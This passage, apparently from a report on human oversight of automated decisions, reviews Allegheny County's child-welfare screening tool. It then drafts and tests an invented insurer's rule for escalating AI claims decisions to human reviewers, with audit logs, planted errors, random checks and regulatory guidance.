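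The county has been inconsistent about whether staff can override the tool. On an older version of its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the department said that staff must investigate any call that reached the "mandatory screen in" threshold. But in its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), it said that this was only the default, and that staff had followed it 61% of the time between December 2016 and November 2018. An early study found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of mandatory cases. Both figures show that "mandatory" was the wrong word, and a new employee who read only the web page could reasonably have thought that nobody was allowed to disagree.

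The outcome also depends on who uses the power. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that senior screeners in the county consistently chose to investigate more often. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. This supports Allegheny's choice to attach defaults only to extreme scores. Even so, the caseworkers rarely changed a decision to match a score.

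Evidence suggests that the tool improved decisions, although much of it comes through the county, which has an interest in a favorable result. Before 2016, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. Afterwards, they investigated fewer low-risk cases and more high-risk ones. One study that the department cites estimates that, among the highest-risk cases, the tool reduced the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points.

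But the Associated Press reviewed research in which the tool flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for "mandatory" investigation, and social workers disagreed with its scores about a third of the time. Both findings could be right, because the tool's flags can be unequal while the final decisions, which people make, are less unequal than before.

It is less clear whether the extra investigations helped families. The department's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) covers a later version of the tool and the policy changes that came with it. Staff investigated more high-risk cases, but the share of investigated children whose families the county accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points. The policy changes may explain some of that fall, since acceptance also declined for a category of reports that the county must investigate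 whatever the score. Findings from other studies are mixed, and the department calls the evidence inconclusive.

Reviewers who can override a tool also can't correct a flaw they can't see. WESA (2023) reported that a family lawyer had complained to the US Justice Department, on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability, about how the tool assesses a family's risk. Screeners would have had trouble spotting such a problem, because the ones researchers interviewed didn't know which data the tool used or how it weighted them.

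The thresholds have probably changed since the tool began. Child Welfare Monitor's 2023 account defines "high risk" as a score of 17 or more and "low risk" as a score below 11, with different age conditions, though the blog may have been imprecise. On its current *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, the department describes the tool as support for professional judgment and gives no threshold, so a family that reads the page can't find out which scores change the default.

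### A specimen clause

The following clause could replace the insurer's sentence. Like the insurer, its figures are invented.

> **Review of claims decisions, version 1, in force from 1 March**
>
> 1. **Decisions covered.** This rule covers every step by which the AI system pays, reduces, refuses or closes a claim, cancels a policy, or orders work on a customer's property. The AI system may not take any other step that affects a customer until the head of claims has added it to this rule.
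>
> 2. **Criteria.** The payment and letter software holds a decision for review if any of these is true:
>    - (a) the customer ticked "we cannot live in the house" or "we cannot lock the house", and would get less than the amount claimed minus the excess;
>    - (b) the decision would cancel a policy or have a contractor scrap or demolish something;
>    - (c) the customer asked for a person;
>    - (d) the customer named an item on the list of new items, or the claim has no readable amount or policy number;
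>    - (e) the AI system reports less than 90% confidence, or reports no confidence figure;
>    - (f) the customer would get at least £500 less than the amount claimed minus the excess;
>    - (g) the payment would bring unreviewed payments to one customer or one bank account above £5,000 in any 365 days.
>
> 3. **Reviewer.** The reviewer is a claims handler with at least two years' experience who has passed the insurer's review test. If no reviewer is at work, the duty claims manager reviews claims under 2(a).
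>
> 4. **Information.** The reviewer sees the claim form, the photographs, the policy and any earlier payments that count towards a limit, and records a provisional answer. The software then shows the AI system's decision and its reasons.
>
> 5. **Powers.** The reviewer may confirm the decision, change it or ask the customer for more information, without anyone's approval. Changing a decision takes no more steps than confirming it. The reviewer may also suspend a type of decision for all customers. The head of claims must answer a suspension by the end of the next working day, and it stays in place until then.
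>
> 6. **Time limits.** The reviewer answers within four hours for claims under 2(a) and within two working days for all others.
>
> 7. **Defaults.** If nobody answers in time:
>    - a claim under 2(a) goes to the duty claims manager. After two more hours without an answer, the insurer pays up to £400 for a hotel or a locksmith, and the claim stays on hold;
>    - the software releases any payment of up to £500 that it held only under 2(e);
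>    - every other decision stays on hold, moves to the front of the queue, and appears in a daily report to the head of claims.
>
> 8. **Exceptions.** The duty claims manager may send any other claim to review and must record the reason. Nobody may cancel a review that paragraph 2 requires. The head of claims may exempt test claims that involve no customer, by listing them in advance.
>
> 9. **Record.** For each review, the software records the criterion, the reviewer, the files opened, the time spent, both answers and the reason for any change. It also records every default that takes effect.
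>
> 10. **Changes.** The head of claims may change the figures in 2(e), (f) and (g) after running the new version on last month's claims. The record of the change gives the date, the reason and the harm expected from reviews that will no longer take place. An increase made because of a backlog ends after 30 days. The board's risk committee must approve any other change.

The criteria in paragraph 2 send all five example claims that readers of "important" disagreed about to review, and a reader doesn't have to decide which matters most. The £150 lock goes to review because the house doesn't lock, the £9,000 kitchen fire because of the payment limit, the £700 fence because of the shortfall, the piano because a contractor would scrap it, and the home battery because it's new.

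The AI system controls only one criterion, its own confidence, which can add a review but never cancel one. The insurer could use its earlier figures to maintain the list of new items, adding an item when it has fewer than 20 past claims for that item and removing it when reviewers have checked about 180 claims without finding an error.

The provisional answer in paragraph 4 is one of the methods that Green considers promising. It makes a reviewer look at the photographs before she knows what the AI system decided. She still needs to see the AI system's reasons afterward, because they may include an exclusion that she missed. The insurer should time this procedure, since the capacity plan depends on a review taking 12 minutes.

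The rule lets a reviewer suspend a type of decision because correcting one mistake doesn't prevent the next. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend letting users of AI agents distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out an entire approach. A reviewer who finds a third claim refused because of the same misreading of a clause can suspend further refusals of that kind that afternoon. The head of claims has to respond to the suspension within a day, because some managers will worry that one reviewer could halt thousands of claims by mistake.

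Under paragraph 7, a missed review deadline releases only small payments, never refusals. Customers want these payments, and wrong ones cost the insurer little. Payments over the limit in 2(g) still wait for a reviewer, because otherwise a dishonest builder could send a large bill in a busy week and wait for the deadline to pass.

Paragraph 10 lets the head of claims control the figures that depend on cost, but not the criteria that protect people who have no home or who ask for a person. The version number and date prevent the kind of confusion that Allegheny's two descriptions of "mandatory" could have caused.

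### Running the clause on last month's claims

Before the clause takes effect, the insurer has to check that no more than 1,090 claims a month will meet the criteria, because its reviewers don't have time for more. It can apply the criteria to last month's 10,000 claims and count the matches. A claim that meets several criteria needs only one review, so the table counts it once, under the first criterion it meets.

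The insurer took the limits in its first draft straight from the threshold formula. Among decisions with at least 90% confidence, 4.5% are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of errors. An £8 review of a reduced or refused claim is therefore worthwhile if the shortfall is more than 8 ÷ (0.045 × 0.8), or about £220. If a wrong payment is too high by a tenth on average, the equivalent limit for payments is about £2,200. For simplicity, these limits ignore correct decisions that reviewers overturn.

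| Criterion | Claims with limits of £220 and £2,200 | Claims with limits of £500 and £5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) House not habitable or lockable | 45 | 45 |
| (b) Cancelling, scrapping or demolishing | 70 | 70 |
| (c) Customer asked for a person | 85 | 85 |
| (d) New item or missing information | 60 | 60 |
| (e) Confidence below 90% | 440 | 440 |
| (f) Shortfall | 620 | 250 |
| (g) Total payments | 390 | 120 |
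| Total | 1,710 | 1,070 |

The first draft would have sent reviewers 620 too many claims. The insurer kept the criteria that protect particular customers and raised both money limits until reviewing a claim at either limit prevented the same expected loss, £18. With limits of £500 and £5,000, the clause escalates 1,070 claims, which leaves room for the duty manager to add one each working day.

This gives up 640 reviews a month, each of which would have prevented roughly £8 to £18 of expected loss, or about £5,100 to £11,500 a month in total. Under paragraph 10, that estimate goes into the record.

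The number of customers who ask for a person is the least certain figure in the table, because last month they had to ask without being prompted. If the new claim form offers a human review and twice as many accept, the total could reach 1,155, and the money limits would have to rise again. The insurer should also test the clause on its busiest month of the past few years. If a month with a bad storm produces 1,900 escalations, the head of claims can work out which limits to raise, and for how long, before the next storm.

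## Checking that the rule is followed and that it works

Once the clause is in force, the insurer has to check separately for compliance, meaning that the right claims went to the right person in time, and for effectiveness, meaning that the reviews corrected wrong decisions. A qualified reviewer could receive every claim that meets a criterion before the deadline and confirm all the decisions without reading the claims. A software fault could also keep a third of the refusals from reaching excellent reviewers.

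A company's own account of its checking doesn't establish whether reviewers follow the rule or whether it works. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight. The answers don't show which outputs the organisations checked or whether the checks found anything.

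### Recomputing which claims needed a review

Paragraph 9 of the clause requires the software to record every review, but those records don't include claims that wrongly skipped review. The insurer should therefore log each of the 10,000 decisions so that an auditor can find those claims too.

| Log field | What the auditor checks with it |
|---|---|
| The claim form as the customer sent it | Whether the customer ticked a box, asked for a person, named a new item or left out the amount |
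| The action, the sum paid, the excess and the bank account | Whether the decision met the criteria on cancellations, shortfalls and total payments |
| The AI system's confidence at the time | Whether it was below 90% |
| The version of the rule in force | Which limits applied that day |
| The criteria that the software found | Whether the software applied the rule correctly |
| The reviewer, and the times when the claim joined the queue and she answered | Whether a qualified person answered before the deadline |
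| The time when the letter or payment went out | Whether the review came first |
| The files opened, both answers and the reason for any change | Whether the reviewer followed the procedure |
| Defaults and exceptions, with a name | Whether anyone cancelled a review that the rule requires |

With this log, the auditor can work out which claims should have gone to a person:

1. She lists the month's claims from the forms that customers submitted, the bank's payments and the letters sent. If she started from the AI system's own list, she would miss any claim that the system had dropped.
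2. She applies paragraph 2 to each claim, using the limits in force that day and a program that someone else wrote. Running the insurer's software again would repeat its faults.
3. She compares the claims that met a criterion with those that a reviewer saw.
4. For the reviewed claims, she checks the reviewer's qualifications, the deadline, and whether any letter went out before the answer.

Suppose the audit gives these invented results:

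| | Went to review | Did not go to review |
|---|---|---|
| Met a criterion | 1,070 | 12 |
| Met no criterion | 20 | 8,898 |

The duty manager sent the 20 extra claims and recorded her reasons, as the rule allows. The 12 missing reviews are breaches. In seven of them, the AI system had closed the claim as "withdrawn", and the software hadn't compared the outcome with the amount claimed. In the other five, the customer had used an old form whose boxes the software couldn't read. The insurer now has to review all 12 claims and fix the software.

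A computer can run this audit on every claim in seconds because the criteria are exact. If the rule instead required review of "important" claims, nobody could work out afterwards which of last month's claims it covered.

The log can't show that anyone thought about a claim. The employers in the ICO's recruitment review could have produced a record of a manager's click for every rejected candidate. Even the entry "opened the photographs" only means that they were on the screen. Reid and colleagues suggest a harder test for AI agents that take many steps. Reviewers reconstruct a finished piece of work from its records, explaining what happened, what evidence the agents used and where a person could have stepped in. The organisation then measures how much the reviewers get right.

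### What the override rate can't show

Suppose the AI system is wrong on 30 of 1,000 reviewed claims, or 3%. Three reviewers could each overturn 30 decisions and do very different work:

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Override rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 3% | 100% |
| Right half the time when she overturns | 15 | 15 | 3% | 50% |
| Picks 3% of the claims at random | About 1 | About 29 | 3% | About 3% |

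The random reviewer does more harm than one who confirms everything, but she looks the same as the perfect reviewer on a manager's monthly chart.

IMDA lists the override rate first among its indicators and notes that a low rate "may signal rubber-stamping behaviours". The ICO's older position, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), was that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the AI system and also couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs.

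Other figures that are easy to collect are just as ambiguous:

| What the insurer sees | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews take 7 minutes instead of 12 | A better screen, or simpler claims | Reviewers skip the photographs | Planted errors |
| Reviews take 20 minutes | A storm brought complicated claims | Reviewers leave files open while they do other work | Timing a few reviews in person |
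| The share of escalated claims falls | A quiet month | The AI system has become more confident but no more accurate | Random checks of claims that nobody escalated |
| One reviewer overturns far more than her colleagues | She gets the hardest claims | She overturns correct decisions, or her colleagues miss errors | Giving the same claims to two reviewers |

IMDA also recommends looking for reviewers whose decisions differ from everyone else's. This is a good way to choose whose work to examine, but the outlier may be the reviewer who is doing the job properly, as when the other two in a group of three have stopped reading the cases.

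### Planted errors

The insurer can measure the catch rate by planting errors, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test of Claude Code. If its reviewers correct 40 of the 50 errors planted in a month, the catch rate is 80%. Because chance matters in a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89% (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions).

That is precise enough to set a threshold. For a £200 loss and an £8 review, a catch rate of 67% gives a threshold of 6.0%, and 89% gives 4.5%. A month's results are too few to judge one reviewer, who gets only about 17 planted errors in that time. If she catches 13 of them, the interval runs from 53% to 90%. After six months she will have had about 100, and catching 80 would narrow the interval to between 71% and 87%.

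The choice of planted errors also affects the result. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of misread photographs but only 65% of misread policy clauses. A test with equal numbers of each would give a catch rate of 80%, but if four out of five real errors concern clauses, the true rate is 71%. The insurer should therefore plant errors like those its AI system makes. Reid and colleagues suggest replaying near misses. For past cases, they recommend that the organisation first have people establish the right answer with enough time and resources, then compare it with what reviewers catch under their normal load.

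A reviewer who overturned every decision would catch all 50 planted errors. The insurer can prevent this by having a second person check a sample of the overturned decisions.

Airports have long used planted errors. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, then records whether the security officer notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that officers are less likely to detect a threat when threats are rare, and that they get almost no feedback without the planted images. The images address both problems and measure performance. Officers at the European airport in the study caught 88% of the planted images, and earlier studies found about 80% to 90%.

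Those rates may overstate how well officers detect real weapons, because an officer who spots a gun because the picture looks wrong might miss a real one. When 51 officers rated 600 of the images, they found flaws or an implausible scenario in 34%, after a correction for how the researchers had sampled the images. A weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no terrorist would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag. The raters had spent an hour learning about such flaws, though, so officers at work probably notice fewer. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the method still serves its purpose.

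A forensic laboratory's work is closer to an insurer's, since test cases need convincing paperwork. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center slips invented cases into its analysts' normal work. Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, its quality staff submitted 973 cases. Analysts completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 as tests. Clues included handwriting that was too neat for a police officer and several kits with consecutive case numbers arriving together. The laboratory gives an analyst a gift card for spotting a test, charges $1 for a wrong guess, and uses the analyst's reasons to improve later tests.

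Disguising a test can change its results. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories seemed to make more errors on disguised samples than on samples they knew to be tests. *Blind testing in firearms* reports that declared tests may inflate accuracy, because analysts can behave differently when they know someone is testing them.

Reviewers may also feel that secret tests are meant to trap them. The insurer can tell them that the tests exist, how many to expect and how it will use the results, without revealing which claims are tests. If a reviewer fails a test, the insurer should first check whether the test itself was wrong. In Houston, every unexpected result came from a mistake in preparing the test. In one case, quality staff had contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. The insurer should retrain a reviewer before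 imposing any penalty. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass an image test before they screen bags again. To apply a similar rule, an insurer would need about six months of results for each reviewer.

No planted claim may turn into a real payment or letter. The tests should use invented customers, and the payment and letter software should block every claim on a list of tests, whatever the reviewer decides. Someone outside the review team should check that list against the queue every evening and keep the tests out of the insurer's statistics and any data used to train the AI system. The Houston laboratory similarly limited its fingerprint tests to types of crime for which analysts search prints only in a local database, and it used an internal list to keep test DNA out of the national database.

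Other software should not remove a planted error before the reviewer sees it. At airports, some software clears simple X-ray images automatically. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) prohibits this software from clearing an image that contains a planted threat.

### Random checks below the threshold

Planted errors test only the reviewers, so the insurer also checks the claims that nobody escalated. Each month it draws 300 of these 8,910 claims at random, and a person decides each one before seeing the AI system's answer.

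If the checks find no errors, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is about 1% by the earlier rule of 3 ÷ n, so up to about 89 of the 8,910 claims could still be wrong.

This insurer should also be suspicious if its checkers find no errors in the 300 sampled claims. In its calibration test, 4.5% of decisions with at least 90% confidence were wrong. At that rate, the chance of finding no errors is about one in a million, so either the AI system has improved a great deal or the checkers are missing its errors. If they catch only 80% of errors, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.25%, or 111 claims. Some of the planted errors should therefore go into the random checks, to measure how many the checkers catch.

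A more believable result would be 12 errors, or 4%. The 95% interval would then be about 2.3% to 6.9%, or roughly 200 to 610 wrong decisions a month, with a best estimate of 356.

The insurer can now estimate how well the whole rule works. Suppose reviewers overturned 178 of the 1,090 escalated decisions, and a second reading of a sample suggests that nine in ten of the overturned decisions, or 160, had been wrong. Since reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see, the escalated claims contained about 160 ÷ 0.8, or 200 errors. Adding the 356 errors in claims that weren't escalated gives 556, of which the rule corrected 160, or 29%. Most of the errors were therefore in claims that reviewers never saw, but many of these errors are small because the criteria pick out expensive claims, so the insurer should make the same calculation in pounds.

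Random checks reveal very little about rare, severe errors. Suppose that each month the AI system wrongly refuses two families who can't live in their houses but didn't tick the box. A monthly sample of 300 claims has a 6.6% chance of including either family's claim. On average the insurer would find the first such claim after about 15 months, and by then about 30 families would have been wrongly refused. To show that such errors affect fewer than one claim in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 checks without finding one, which would take more than eight years at 300 a month.

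The insurer has to look for these errors directly, for instance by reading every complaint about a refusal and phoning some of the customers who skipped the question about their house. It could also include more refusals in the sample, as long as it weights each type of claim by its share of all claims when it calculates the overall error rate.

### Results that should change the rule

The insurer should decide in advance which results require a response. Otherwise a manager with a long queue can explain away each one as it arrives. With the roles in the specimen clause, the list might look like this:

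| Result | Response | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| A claim met a criterion but skipped review | Review it now and fix the software | Head of claims |
| Reviewers catch 34 or fewer of 50 planted errors | Check the tests, then the workload, the screen and the training | Head of claims |
| A group of claims has an error rate above its threshold | Lower a limit, or add a criterion for that group | Head of claims for a limit, risk committee for a new criterion |
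| Reviews take up over 90% of reviewers' time for a month | Hire, or raise a money limit and record the expected harm | Head of claims, and whoever controls the staff budget |
| Reviewers correct the same mistake three times | Suspend that type of decision until engineers fix the cause | The reviewer, then the head of claims by the next working day |
| An unreviewed refusal wrongly leaves a family without a home | Hold every refusal until the cause is known | Head of claims at once, and the risk committee before refusals resume |

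The limit of 34 allows for chance variation. If the true catch rate were still 80%, reviewers would catch 34 or fewer only about 3% of the time.

If the catch rate is low, an organization should improve its reviews before it changes the threshold. When reviewers are short of time, the options Reid and colleagues give are to slow the system down, pause its less important work or add reviewers.

A reviewer can't carry out most of these responses. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which changes the AI system or the organisation around it. A reviewer can correct a refusal in 12 minutes, but she can't retrain the system or hire a colleague, so the results have to go to the managers who can.

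The insurer needs a fallback for the most serious failures. The ICO's *Human review*, a page of advice on auditing AI systems, suggests a manual or partly manual process and an agreed period for developers to fix the fault. Three reviewers can't decide 10,000 claims by hand, but the insurer could let payments continue and hold only the refusals.

Some changes should prompt new measurements even when every result so far looks good. IMDA advises organisations to define triggers for reviewing a change to their agents. For the insurer, these would include a new model, new policy wording and a new claim form, because the existing error rates were measured without them.

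### What regulators and guidance ask for

Current guidance asks for more records than tests.

| Source | Indirect evidence | Direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Override rates, response times and unusual reviewers | Its examples are all indirect |
| ICO, on auditing | A log of overrides with reasons, and reports to senior management | Tests of the AI system with a planned sample size, target accuracy and tolerance |
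| Reid and colleagues | Age of the queue, approvals per hour, time per review, escalation and override rates | The share of planted errors that reviewers detect |

The ICO's tests measure the AI system's error rate, as the insurer's random checks do. The ICO also suggests testing the reviewers through "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, but this is optional. Reid and colleagues come closest to measuring a catch rate, but their report is advice that the Australian government paid for and has no legal force. None of the three sets a minimum catch rate, so an organisation could thoroughly document a rate of 30% without breaching a minimum. Airports do set one, and an officer who falls below it has to stop screening.

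Regulators also want to know whether errors fall more heavily on some groups. According to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*, the ICO expects employers that automate recruitment decisions to test for bias regularly and review it monthly. Bias is hard to measure in small groups. If 5% of the insurer's customers claim in a foreign language, a random sample of 300 claims will include about 15 of theirs. Even if all 15 decisions were right, the true error rate for this group could be as high as 18%. The insurer would have to combine samples from many months or deliberately check more of these claims.

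### The time that measurement takes

A claims manager could object that 300 random checks and 50 planted errors use 70 hours a month that reviewers could spend on escalated claims. The objection is stronger because the capacity plan leaves out the time needed to prepare the planted errors. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like Houston's needs at least two full-time staff, although Houston's covers six kinds of laboratory work. If each planted claim took the insurer half an hour to prepare, 50 would take 25 hours and cost £1,000 at £40 an hour.

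When the insurer raised its money limits, it gave up reviews that would each have prevented between £8 and £18 of expected loss. Measurement displaces another 350 of these reviews a month, which would together prevent at most £6,300 of expected loss. This brings the total cost of measurement to as much as £7,300 a month, or about £88,000 a year. That figure is too high if the insurer holds each decision until its random check is over, because the check then also corrects any error it finds.

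Suppose the catch rate falls from 80% to 40% and nobody notices for six months. Reviewers would correct 80 of the 200 errors in each month's escalated claims instead of 160. If each error costs £200, the insurer and its customers would lose an extra £16,000 a month, or £96,000 in total, which is more than a year of measurement would cost.

The manager still has a point about the amount. After a year of steady results, the insurer could halve the number of planted errors and combine results from two months at a time. But it should make the cut in quiet months rather than after a storm, when reviewers are most likely to rush.
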